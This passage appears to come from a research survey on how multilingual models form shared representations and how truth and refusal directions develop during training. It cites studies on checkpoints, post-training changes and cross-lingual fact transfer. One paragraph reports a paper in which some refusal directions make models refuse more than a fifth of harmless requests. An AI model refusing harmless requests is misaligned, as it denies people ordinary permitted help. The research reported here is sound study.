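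Models can also develop some shared representations from very little multilingual data. Körner and colleagues repeated their experiment on OLMo-2 7B, whose training text is English apart from small amounts of other languages that filters missed. Patching with representations averaged over other languages worked to some extent, and improved during training. It worked better in Apertus 8B, which was trained on over 1,800 languages. However, that model's first checkpoint comes after 210 billion tokens, so it shows little of how the sharing began.

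### Truth and refusal directions during training

The timelines for nouns and verb agreement may not apply to refusal. A model learns nouns and verbs from ordinary text in every language, whereas developers teach it to refuse in a later stage of training. The checkpoints of BLOOM, EuroLLM and the nine-language model all predate that stage.

Training after pretraining changes a model's middle layers. Specht and colleagues compared successive stages of Tulu 3, a chat model built on Llama-3.1-8B. The largest change came when developers first trained the base model on example conversations, and it was strongest from about layer 15 to layer 22. Further training on preferences had a much smaller effect. The researchers compared the general structure of activations, not refusal or differences between languages.

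No known study follows truth or refusal directions through training in several languages. The closest is *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), which tracks refusal directions through a special form of safety training. Many directions from different stages of that training were still active in the finished models. In each of three models, four to six of these directions could individually make the model refuse more than a fifth of harmless requests. The paper doesn't compare languages, so it can't show whether such directions start out specific to English and spread to other languages, or are shared from the beginning.

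For truth, researchers could begin by computing a truth direction in several languages at each existing EuroLLM checkpoint and measuring how g and s(*L*) change. They would also need to check which facts the model knows in each language. When Gaber and colleagues added their invented facts to real English and Arabic text, the transfer score was only 0.9 for the 360-million-parameter model and 5.9 for the 7-billion-parameter one. In the smaller model, over 100 Arabic texts about a fact improved English answers about as much as one English text did.

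Extra training that pulled the activations of translated passages together didn't solve this, and the score was still only 2.5. Replacing Arabic words with English dictionary equivalents before the model read them raised it to as much as 12.6. An English truth probe could therefore fail on Arabic statements because the model never learned those facts in Arabic, even if both languages use the same truth direction.
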